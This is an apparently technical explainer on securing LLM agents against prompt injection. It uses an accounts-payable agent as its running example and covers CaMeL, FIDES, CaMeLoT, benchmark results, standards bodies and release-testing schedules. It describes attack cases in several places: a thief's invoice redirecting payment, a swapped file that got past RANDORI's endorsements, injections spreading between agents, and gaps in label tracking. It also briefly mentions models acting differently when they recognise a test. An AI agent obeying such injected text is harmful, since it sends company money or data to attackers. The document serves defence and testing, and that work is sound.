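In the plan-then-execute design, the model lists its tool calls before it reads anything from outside. A hostile email can't add a call to the list, but it can still change what goes into a call, such as the account number. The dual LLM design, which Willison proposed in 2023, uses two copies of a model: a privileged one that plans and can call tools but never receives untrusted text, and a quarantined one that reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary code passes the quarantined model's answers as named variables, so the privileged model can write "pay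 the amount in variable 3" without receiving its contents.

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, combines this separation with a record of where every value came from. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL's privileged model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and attaches labels called "capabilities" to each value, recording its sources and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a small function, called a policy, that checks the labels and allows or refuses the call.

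Suppose the company's standing instruction is to pay the newest invoice if it matches an approved order. The privileged model might write this plan:

```
email = read_inbox("newest")
invoice = extract("order reference, amount, account", email)
order = query_orders(invoice.reference)
if invoice.amount == order.amount:
    schedule_payment(invoice.account, order.amount)
else:
    send_email("manager", "Please check this invoice")
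```

A thief posing as a supplier has sent an invoice that cites a real order and asks for payment into a new account. CaMeL would handle it like this:

1. The interpreter fetches the email and labels it as coming from the inbox, which the company doesn't trust. The privileged model has finished the plan and never sees the email.
2. The quarantined model reads the email and fills in the reference, the amount and the account. The account is now the thief's, and its label shows that it came from the email.
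3. If the email also asks for a list of all orders, nothing happens. The quarantined model can't call a tool, and no line of the plan sends such a list.
4. The interpreter looks up the order and finds that the amounts agree.
5. Before scheduling the payment, the interpreter runs the payment policy, which requires an account from a trusted source. The label shows that this one came from an email, so the interpreter refuses the call.

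The refusal doesn't depend on how persuasive the email was. It also compensates for a careless plan, since the privileged model should have taken the account number from the company's files. The corrected plan would ignore the new number. A supplier who really has changed banks would have to wait until someone confirmed the change by phone and updated the file.

Strict labelling can block ordinary payments even with the better plan. The order reference came from the email, so the lookup result depends on untrusted text. If labels pass from a tool's inputs to its results, the account on file becomes untrusted too, and the interpreter would refuse the payment. The team would need to explicitly exempt any account on file, whoever caused the lookup. That seems reasonable, but an email could still influence which approved supplier gets paid.

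### Labels instead of a fixed plan

Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), keeps the usual loop in which the model chooses one step at a time, so it doesn't require a complete plan at the start. It labels everything the model reads. One label records whether the data is trustworthy, and another records who may read it. Tracking data this way is called information-flow control.

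If the model reads an untrusted email, everything it does afterwards counts as untrusted, and the policy blocks consequential actions such as payments. David C quotes a simple version of this rule, that a model processing someone's information should have only that person's privileges. Applied strictly, the rule would prevent the agent from paying anything after reading its first invoice. FIDES therefore puts the email in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can call a quarantined model to extract details from the email, or to answer a question about it with only yes or no. A policy may allow a payment that depends on a yes-or-no answer, because a thief who controls the answer can change a yes to a no but can't use it to supply an account number.

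The label listing who may read the data would help prevent one supplier's prices from leaking to another. If supplier A and the staff may read A's prices, and supplier B and the staff may read B's, then only the staff may read a message based on both. The code would block that message from going to B even if it only hinted at A's prices, because the label depends on the data used to write the message, not on its wording.

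Costa and colleagues prove that their tracking prevents forbidden direct flows of information. It doesn't prevent indirect flows, in which an observer infers information from the actions the agent chose. Preventing those as well would rule out too much useful work.

### Tasks completed and cost

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77 percent of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent, and that no injections of the kind it was designed to stop succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. At that ratio, an invoice that costs $0.22 to process would cost about $0.61, and a company that processes 100,000 invoices a year would spend roughly $40,000 more.

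The loss is much larger on AgentDojo's banking tasks, which are the closest to the accounts-payable agent's work. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on them and compared it with their own agent, RANDORI. The first three rows below come from Costa and colleagues and the rest from Garby and colleagues:

| Agent on banking tasks | Model | Tasks completed without attacks | Successful attacks |
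|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | GPT-4o | 98.8% | 48 |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | GPT-4o | 37.5% | None |
| FIDES with policy checks | GPT-4o | 52.5% | None |
| CaMeL without policy checks | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL with policy checks | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | None of 231 |
| RANDORI with policy checks | GPT-5.2 | 75% | 2 of 432 |

The policy checks stopped the attacks even on an ordinary agent. FIDES lets an agent complete more tasks under the same checks. With only 16 banking tasks, the difference between 75 and 66.7 percent could easily be chance, but the drop to 37.5 percent is probably real.

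RANDORI completes more tasks because its plans can contain endorsements, explicit statements that a particular untrusted value may be treated as trusted. The model writes them before it reads anything from outside, and a reviewer can find them in the plan. When Garby and colleagues removed endorsements, the share of tasks completed fell by 10 to 12 percentage points on the two models they tested.

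They also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. For example, a program can reveal a secret by skipping a step, because CaMeL changes labels only on the steps that run. To rule out such gaps, they defined a small programming language for agents and proved that its labels limit what protected data can influence. A computer checked the proofs, which cover both the design and the interpreter that runs the agent.

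Other systems also try to recover lost work. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes PRUDENTIA, whose planner takes the policies into account from the start. The paper reports that PRUDENTIA completes more tasks with less human approval than earlier systems under the same policies. *APPA* (2026) presents a system that responds to a failed check by offering permitted ways to continue. It completed between 64 and 91 percent of tasks, with no observed attacks in 1,320 protected runs.

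These attack counts are weaker evidence than they appear. In 97 of the 144 combinations of banking task and attack, the attack needed a step that a sensible plan would never include, so only the other 47 tested the policies. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) found that its models resisted all 105 attacks in AgentDojo's messaging tasks even with the policies switched off, so a perfect score on that test does not show whether the policies work.

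Most of the attacks were also chosen in advance, as they were in tests of the filters that later failed. Narisetty and colleagues, whose company builds security tools of this kind, tried an adaptive attack on Progent, a system that checks each tool call against a list of rules. Progent had cut the attack success rate from 25.8 to 4.2 percent, and the adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6 percent of the time. But they tested one attack design on a small model, and they acknowledge that the attack may have been weak. Progent also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45 to 27 percent.

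For systems such as CaMeL, reasoning about the code is the better evidence. An attacker has to find an error in the label check, a way around it, or a harmful action that the rules permit, because persuasive wording can't change the check's result.

### What the rules leave open

RANDORI's two failures were of the last kind. The user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The plan was correct, and it endorsed the file as trusted. Garby and colleagues note that CaMeL's developers encountered the same case and excluded it from the attacks their system was meant to stop.

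The accounts-payable agent has a similar weakness with duplicate invoices from approved suppliers, because every value in them can have an acceptable label even if the invoice's claims are false. Labels only record where a statement came from. An email can also mislead a person without triggering any action. If the quarantined model summarises an invoice for the manager and text in the invoice causes it to write "the supplier confirmed this by phone", the manager may approve a payment that the code had correctly blocked.

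Planning ahead is also difficult when a task's steps depend on what the agent reads. An email may contain an invoice, a complaint or a request to sign in to a new supplier portal, and a plan written beforehand has to anticipate all of them. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as needing a change of plan along the way. By Costa and colleagues' broader definition, 7 of the 16 banking tasks alone depend on what the agent reads. AgentDyn's own 60 tasks all require replanning, and CaMeL and other systems that rely on an initial plan completed far fewer of them.

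The company could reduce this problem by having a quarantined model sort each email into one of a few categories, each with a plan that a programmer has already reviewed. A thief could still get an email into the wrong category but could not add a new category. Any email that fits no category would go to a person. This is practical for invoices, which mostly look alike, but much less so for a general-purpose assistant.

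CaMeL's protection can also fail when one agent passes work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One agent read a database that contained a hostile instruction, and a coordinating agent put the result into its request to a third agent that could send email. The third agent treated the whole request as trusted and sent private data to an outside address. The same could happen if the company used one agent to summarise invoices and another to pay them. To prevent this, the researchers sent instructions and data between agents through separate channels. On their benchmark, 12.9 percent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent and none with the separate channels.

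### Checking the rule before release

Once the payment rule is in ordinary code, the team can use the older methods of early detection on it. Security engineers call code that checks every attempt to use something valuable a reference monitor. The idea dates from 1972 and has three requirements, each of which suggests a conventional check:

- The program must always run the check. Static analysis can list every place where the code contacts the bank and show whether any of them skips the rule.
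- Nobody may tamper with the check. A review of permissions should cover the data the rule relies on as well as its code. If the agent could also edit supplier records, a thief's email could first put a new account on file and then have the agent pay it.
- The check must be small enough to verify. A colleague can read a few lines that compare an account with a list, and conventional tests can cover accounts on file, unknown accounts and missing numbers.

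For these tests, the team can replace the model with a small program that always requests a payment to a thief. No real model could behave worse in this respect, so the team doesn't need to run each test 3,000 times or repeat it when the provider releases a new model. They can run it on every code change, like the regression test for the SQL flaw.

CaMeL's plans allow an even earlier check, because each plan is a program that exists before any tool runs. CaMeLoT, the extension that Nikolaou and colleagues built, converts the plan into a diagram of all the steps it could take. A model checker, a program that examines every path through such a diagram, then looks for one that breaks a rule. Their rule for payments is

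$$\mathbf{AG}\,\bigl(\text{pay} \Rightarrow \neg(\text{recipient tainted} \lor \text{amount tainted})\bigr)$$

$\mathbf{AG}$ means "at every point on every path", and "tainted" means the value may depend on untrusted data. The careless plan above breaks this rule because its recipient comes from the email. CaMeLoT would reject the plan before the agent opened the inbox and send the offending path back to the planning model for repair.

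CaMeLoT could express 22 of the 28 CaMeL policies that its developers tried to reproduce. The other six depend on facts known only at run time, such as who currently has access to a shared file. CaMeLoT can also enforce rules about the order of calls, which is hard for CaMeL's policies because they check one call at a time. The team could forbid plans that pay the same invoice more than once, and CaMeLoT would then reject a plan that splits 10,000 into three payments to avoid the manager. It would not detect three payments made in separate runs, so the payment tool should still add up what the company has paid on each invoice.

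Programming languages can provide similar checks. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, have the agent write its actions in a restricted form of Scala. The compiler rejects any code that could pass protected data to an unauthorised outlet. They say these guarantees "hold for all inputs rather than only the tested ones", provided the compiler and the library of permitted operations are correct. DeepClause, in *Static taint analysis for LLM agents*, describes a smaller version for agents written as logic programs. Its analyser needs only about 200 lines of code.

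*SPA* (2026) points out that guarantees based on a separate policy for each tool depend on those policies being correct and complete. If a programmer adds a refund tool and forgets to give it a policy, the proofs about the payment tool will still hold, but they won't stop money from leaving through the refund tool. The release pipeline can reject any tool that has no policy, and people can review the policies as they would other security code.

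The team also has to measure how much legitimate work the rules block. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL and CaMeLoT on 97 tasks without any attacks, and both systems blocked the same 17. For the accounts-payable agent, each blocked invoice adds to the approvals a manager has to read.

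## What do standards and developers require before release?

Several official documents tell developers to test AI systems before release, but the best-known ones don't specify how many runs to make or how many failures to accept. A company releasing an accounts-payable agent has to choose those numbers itself.

### Responses to NIST's request

NIST limited its January 2026 request to agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves, such as payments, and excluded ordinary chatbots. It asked how to find flaws during development, how patching an agent differs from patching other software, and how far developers can already undo an agent's unwanted actions. More than 930 organizations and individuals commented, according to Cybersecurity Dive, but *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) counts just over 80 substantive comments.

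NIST's own analysis, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), reports wide agreement that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply to agents but need adapting. Wallsten and Oh Lam found that respondents most commonly wanted to add agent-specific supplements to NIST's existing frameworks instead of writing a new one. They write that almost everyone took this view, including Amazon, Microsoft and Hitachi, but give no count. Companies that already follow the existing frameworks have an obvious reason to want to keep them.

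*NIST RFI Response* (Mallah, 2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, explains that the old frameworks fall short because they assume a system has a fixed set of points an attacker can reach and always gives the same output for the same input. Mallah accepts that principles such as giving each program as few permissions as possible still apply to agents.

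BSA, a software trade group, told NIST that agents' "non-deterministic behavior" makes them hard to control with rule-based security. Perplexity, CrowdStrike and other commenters argued that every agent needs at least one layer of deterministic enforcement outside the model. Both views can be right, because a short rule can list the accounts that an agent's payment tool may pay, even though nobody can write a rule that covers every sentence that might mislead the model.

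Mallah also proposes matching the amount of testing to the agent. Before release, the developer would describe how independently the agent acts, what authority it has, how much harm it could cause, and where it runs. A research assistant that can only read files would need far less testing than a system that can make payments. The tests would include hostile text from every data source the agent uses, contradictory instructions from different people, and partial system failures. People with no commercial interest in the release would identify the risks.

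Mallah argues that no test result is valid unless the testers have checked whether the model acts differently when it recognizes a test. This warning is sound for the model's own choices but too strong for controls in ordinary code.

### Three to five nines

Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) gives the most specific numbers. The researchers had tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and focused mainly on failures that involve no attacker. They wrote that autonomous operation in areas such as critical infrastructure will probably require 99.9 to 99.999 percent reliability ("three to five nines"), and that no agent came close as of March 2026.

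IEC 61508, an international standard for industrial safety systems, sets stricter failure targets where a failure would do more harm. For functions that rarely have to act, such as an emergency shutdown, its four levels run from one failure in ten demands to one in 100,000. The researchers' range matches the two strictest levels, though they don't derive it from the standard.

The target for an accounts-payable agent should depend on the consequences of a failure and on whether a person checks the result. The range does not directly apply, because an accounts-payable department is not critical infrastructure. The Princeton researchers point out that an agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time may be a good assistant but unacceptable working on its own. If a manager reviews every payment the agent proposes, the company can tolerate a higher failure rate than if the agent pays suppliers directly.

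The researchers run each task five times, which is too few to show that an agent meets their targets. Five runs can reveal an agent that approves a refund on three attempts and denies it on two, but an agent that fails once in 1,000 runs would pass all five 99.5 percent of the time. Demonstrating a 99.999 percent success rate would take about 300,000 runs without a failure.

### What the main documents ask for

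NIST's guidance for developers who build or use AI models is SP 800-218A. In it, Booth, Souppaya and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, add recommendations on AI to NIST's general framework for secure development. Before release, they ask for:

- Threat modeling that covers risks specific to AI, such as malicious inputs and poisoned training data.
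- A design review by someone who did not work on the design.
- Scans of every model for malware, vulnerabilities and backdoors.
- Tests of the running system, which may include penetration testing and red teaming (a structured effort to find a system's flaws, often by attacking it). Teams should consider automating these as regression tests.
- New tests whenever someone retrains the model or adds a data source.
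- Criteria for when to stop using a model or return to an earlier version.

Most of this suits the accounts-payable agent, but two items are insufficient. A clean scan doesn't rule out a backdoor in a model's weights, and the conditions for retesting leave out changes that matter for agents, such as a reworded prompt or a new tool description.

Booth and colleagues tell organizations to define their own criteria for security checks, and do not specify a number of runs or an acceptable failure rate. They describe their document as a starting point, not a checklist. It does not cover deploying or operating AI systems.

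NIST planned to finish revising the general framework by the end of March 2026, adding a practice on robust and reliable software updates. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that supports continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. The proof is a reason to test again after release, but testing before release is still just as useful. In November, NIST (2026) published a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents and ways to limit them, with comments open until December 18. The taxonomy gives testers a common vocabulary, and NIST intends it to inform later standards.

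OWASP, the non-profit behind the threat lists, also publishes an AI testing guide. It catalogues tests for the application, model, infrastructure and data, including tests for indirect prompt injection and for agents that exceed their limits. Teams can use it to decide what to test, but it doesn't set a general pass mark for release.

In February 2026, Microsoft announced an extension of its Security Development Lifecycle to AI. It covers threat modeling for AI, monitoring, protection of agents' memory, agents' identities and permissions, model release, and ways to shut a system down. A reviewer can confirm that most of these controls are present. The announcement doesn't specify a maximum failure rate for products.

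The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring a numerical threshold. Providers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk must first choose measures and "probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose, then test the system against them. The systems must also be appropriately accurate, robust and secure, with protection against inputs crafted to make the model fail.

Most of these duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Companies in those fields should check which dates are in force. Paying invoices is not on the Act's list, so the accounts-payable agent is probably not high-risk.

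| Document | Number of runs | Acceptable failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| SP 800-218A | None | None; the organization defines its own criteria |
| OWASP's testing guide | No general minimum | None |
| Microsoft's announcement | None | None |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | None | The provider must define thresholds before testing |
| Princeton University's proposals | Five per task | 0.1% to 0.001% for autonomous work in critical areas |

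There are good reasons not to set the same limit for every agent. A limit that suits payments would be far too strict for an agent that sorts support tickets, and trade groups warned NIST that rigid requirements could lock in today's methods before anyone knows which work best. A test with thousands of runs is also a bigger burden for a small developer than for Amazon. But a standard could let customers compare agents by requiring developers to state their own limit, the number of runs and how they produced the test inputs.

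Wallsten and Oh Lam expect that a published NIST standard, even if voluntary, would become a benchmark for reasonable care in negligence cases, and that government buyers and insurers would adopt it too.

### Banks and medical devices

US banks have long used statistical models whose results are uncertain, for example to estimate how many borrowers will default. In 2011 two bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance on the risk that such models are wrong or that staff misuse them. They asked banks to keep an inventory of their models and to have each one validated by people who did not build it. Validation consisted of reviewing the model's reasoning and data, continuing to monitor it, and comparing its predictions with what happened.

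The guidance also called for "effective challenge", meaning that reviewers need the expertise and authority to get a model changed. This is probably the most useful idea for agent developers. A programmer who has spent a month on a prompt is a poor judge of whether 3 failures in 1,000 runs are acceptable, especially the day before a release. The comparison with real outcomes is also useful. For the accounts-payable agent, it would mean checking payments against delivery records every month.

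The banking approach fits agents imperfectly because it was designed for models that produce estimates for people or other programs to use, whereas an agent can make a payment itself. Banks don't seem to think existing guidance is enough. Cybersecurity Dive reports that two of their trade groups asked NIST for examples of how to validate agents and for material on secure dealings with other parties.

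Medical devices offer a way to handle updates. A manufacturer that significantly changes an approved device normally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again, which is impractical for software that the manufacturer retrains often. The FDA therefore accepts a predetermined change control plan, which has three parts:

1. A description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make.
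2. The method for making and testing each change, including the results it must achieve.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes.

If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

An agent developer could copy this by writing down the pass mark for a new model before seeing its results. If the team has already agreed that 2 failures are too many, it is much harder to argue that 3 are close enough to 1. But the plan works best when the developer controls every change. A manufacturer decides when to retrain its model, while the accounts-payable team may rent a model that its provider can update or retire. The team also has no regulator to review its plan, so it needs an independent reviewer like those in banks.

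### Choosing a failure rate for the accounts-payable agent

Suppose ordinary code already blocks payments to accounts not on file, adds up the payments for each invoice, and allows email only to colleagues. The main risk that still depends on the model's judgment is that it will pay a reworded duplicate invoice from an approved supplier.

The team can choose a failure rate by comparing the cost of testing with the cost of the failures. Suppose the company receives 1,000 such duplicates a year, worth $2,000 each on average, and releases a new version of the agent every month. Each run costs $0.22, as in the earlier estimate, and the team allows one failure per test. The yearly costs are roughly:

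| Failure rate to rule out | Runs per release | Testing | Duplicates paid at that rate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 475 | $1,250 | $20,000 | $21,250 |
| 0.1% | 4,750 | $12,500 | $2,000 | $14,500 |
| 0.01% | 47,500 | $125,000 | $200 | $125,200 |

Of these three limits, 0.1 percent has the lowest total cost. The calculation is rough because it assumes that the agent only just meets the limit and that no supplier returns the money. It also treats the duplicates as honest mistakes, whereas a dishonest supplier could reuse any wording that works.

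### A test schedule

With that limit, the team could use this schedule:

| When | Tests | Runs of the agent | Result that blocks the change or raises an alarm | Model cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every code change | Code analysis, conventional tests and a short live test | 30 | Any failed conventional test, or 2 failures in the live test | $6.60 |
| Every night | A new random sample of ordinary and hostile emails | 200 | 5 failures | $44 |
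| Before release | Different reworded duplicates | 4,750 | 2 duplicates paid | $1,045 |
| Before release | Genuine invoices that resemble duplicates | 500 | More than 50 referred to a manager | $110 |
| Before release | A new search for attacks that adapts to the agent | 1,000 | Any forbidden payment or email that gets past the code | $220, plus the attacking model |

On every code change, the pipeline runs the conventional tests, including the stand-in model that always tries to pay a thief, and checks each tool's policy and description. It also runs the agent live 30 times to catch obvious damage. Suppose the agent normally breaks a rule in 0.5 percent of runs on the test emails, mostly by requesting payments that the code refuses. An unchanged agent would then fail the live test about 1 percent of the time, while an agent that now broke a rule in 10 percent of runs would fail it about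 82 percent of the time.

Every night, the team does 200 runs and raises an alarm if five or more fail. At the normal failure rate of 0.5 percent, one run fails on average, and a false alarm occurs about once in nine months. If the rate rose to 5 percent, the alarm would have about a 97 percent chance of going off on the first night. If the rate rose only to 1 percent, the alarm would go off on about one night in 20. The team should therefore also watch the monthly total, which at that rate would be about 60 failures over 30 nights instead of the normal 30.

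The team runs these tests on the exact version it plans to ship. Passing the gate for duplicates supports the claim, with 95 percent confidence, that the agent pays fewer than 0.1 percent of duplicates like those in the test. An agent that actually pays 0.1 percent would pass only 5 percent of the time, and one that pays 0.01 percent would pass 92 percent of the time. Requiring 3,000 runs with no failures would support the same claim for less money, but the agent that pays 0.01 percent would pass only 74 percent of the time.

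Every email in this gate's test set is a duplicate, so any scheduled payment is a failure, and the team doesn't need a second model to judge the results. Producing 4,750 duplicates that really differ from one another is harder. The team could start from the company's past invoices and vary the wording, layout, language and delivery details, then have someone check a sample. If each run takes a minute and the test system handles 50 at a time, the whole set takes about an hour and a half.

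The 500 genuine invoices prevent a useless agent from passing the gate. An agent that referred every invoice to a manager would never pay a duplicate, but it wouldn't save the company any work. The attack search looks for new weaknesses, so the team should record how often the attacks succeeded but not treat that as the agent's general failure rate.

If a version fails the gate, the team should repair it and test the new version on fresh duplicates, with a stricter limit to allow for the extra attempt.

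Following the FDA's example, the team should also decide in advance which changes need the full set of release tests. These changes would include a new model version, new model settings, a reworded prompt, a changed tool description, and any new tool or data source. A new tool also needs a new threat model. An edit to ordinary code needs only the first row of tests if it doesn't change what the model reads or what the tools allow.

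The schedule also needs a rule for stopping the agent. Booth and colleagues suggest being ready to stop using a model at any time and continue the work by other means, which here requires keeping enough staff to process invoices by hand. If a payment reaches an account that is not on file, the scaffold should stop all payments immediately, because a control that should be absolute has failed. Mallah similarly argues that monitoring for higher-risk agents must be able to shut them down without waiting for a person's approval.

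The response to paid duplicates can be less drastic. The company receives about 83 reworded duplicates a month. At a failure rate of 0.1 percent, it would pay two or more in the same month only about once every 300 months. If that happens, the team should return to the previous version while it investigates.
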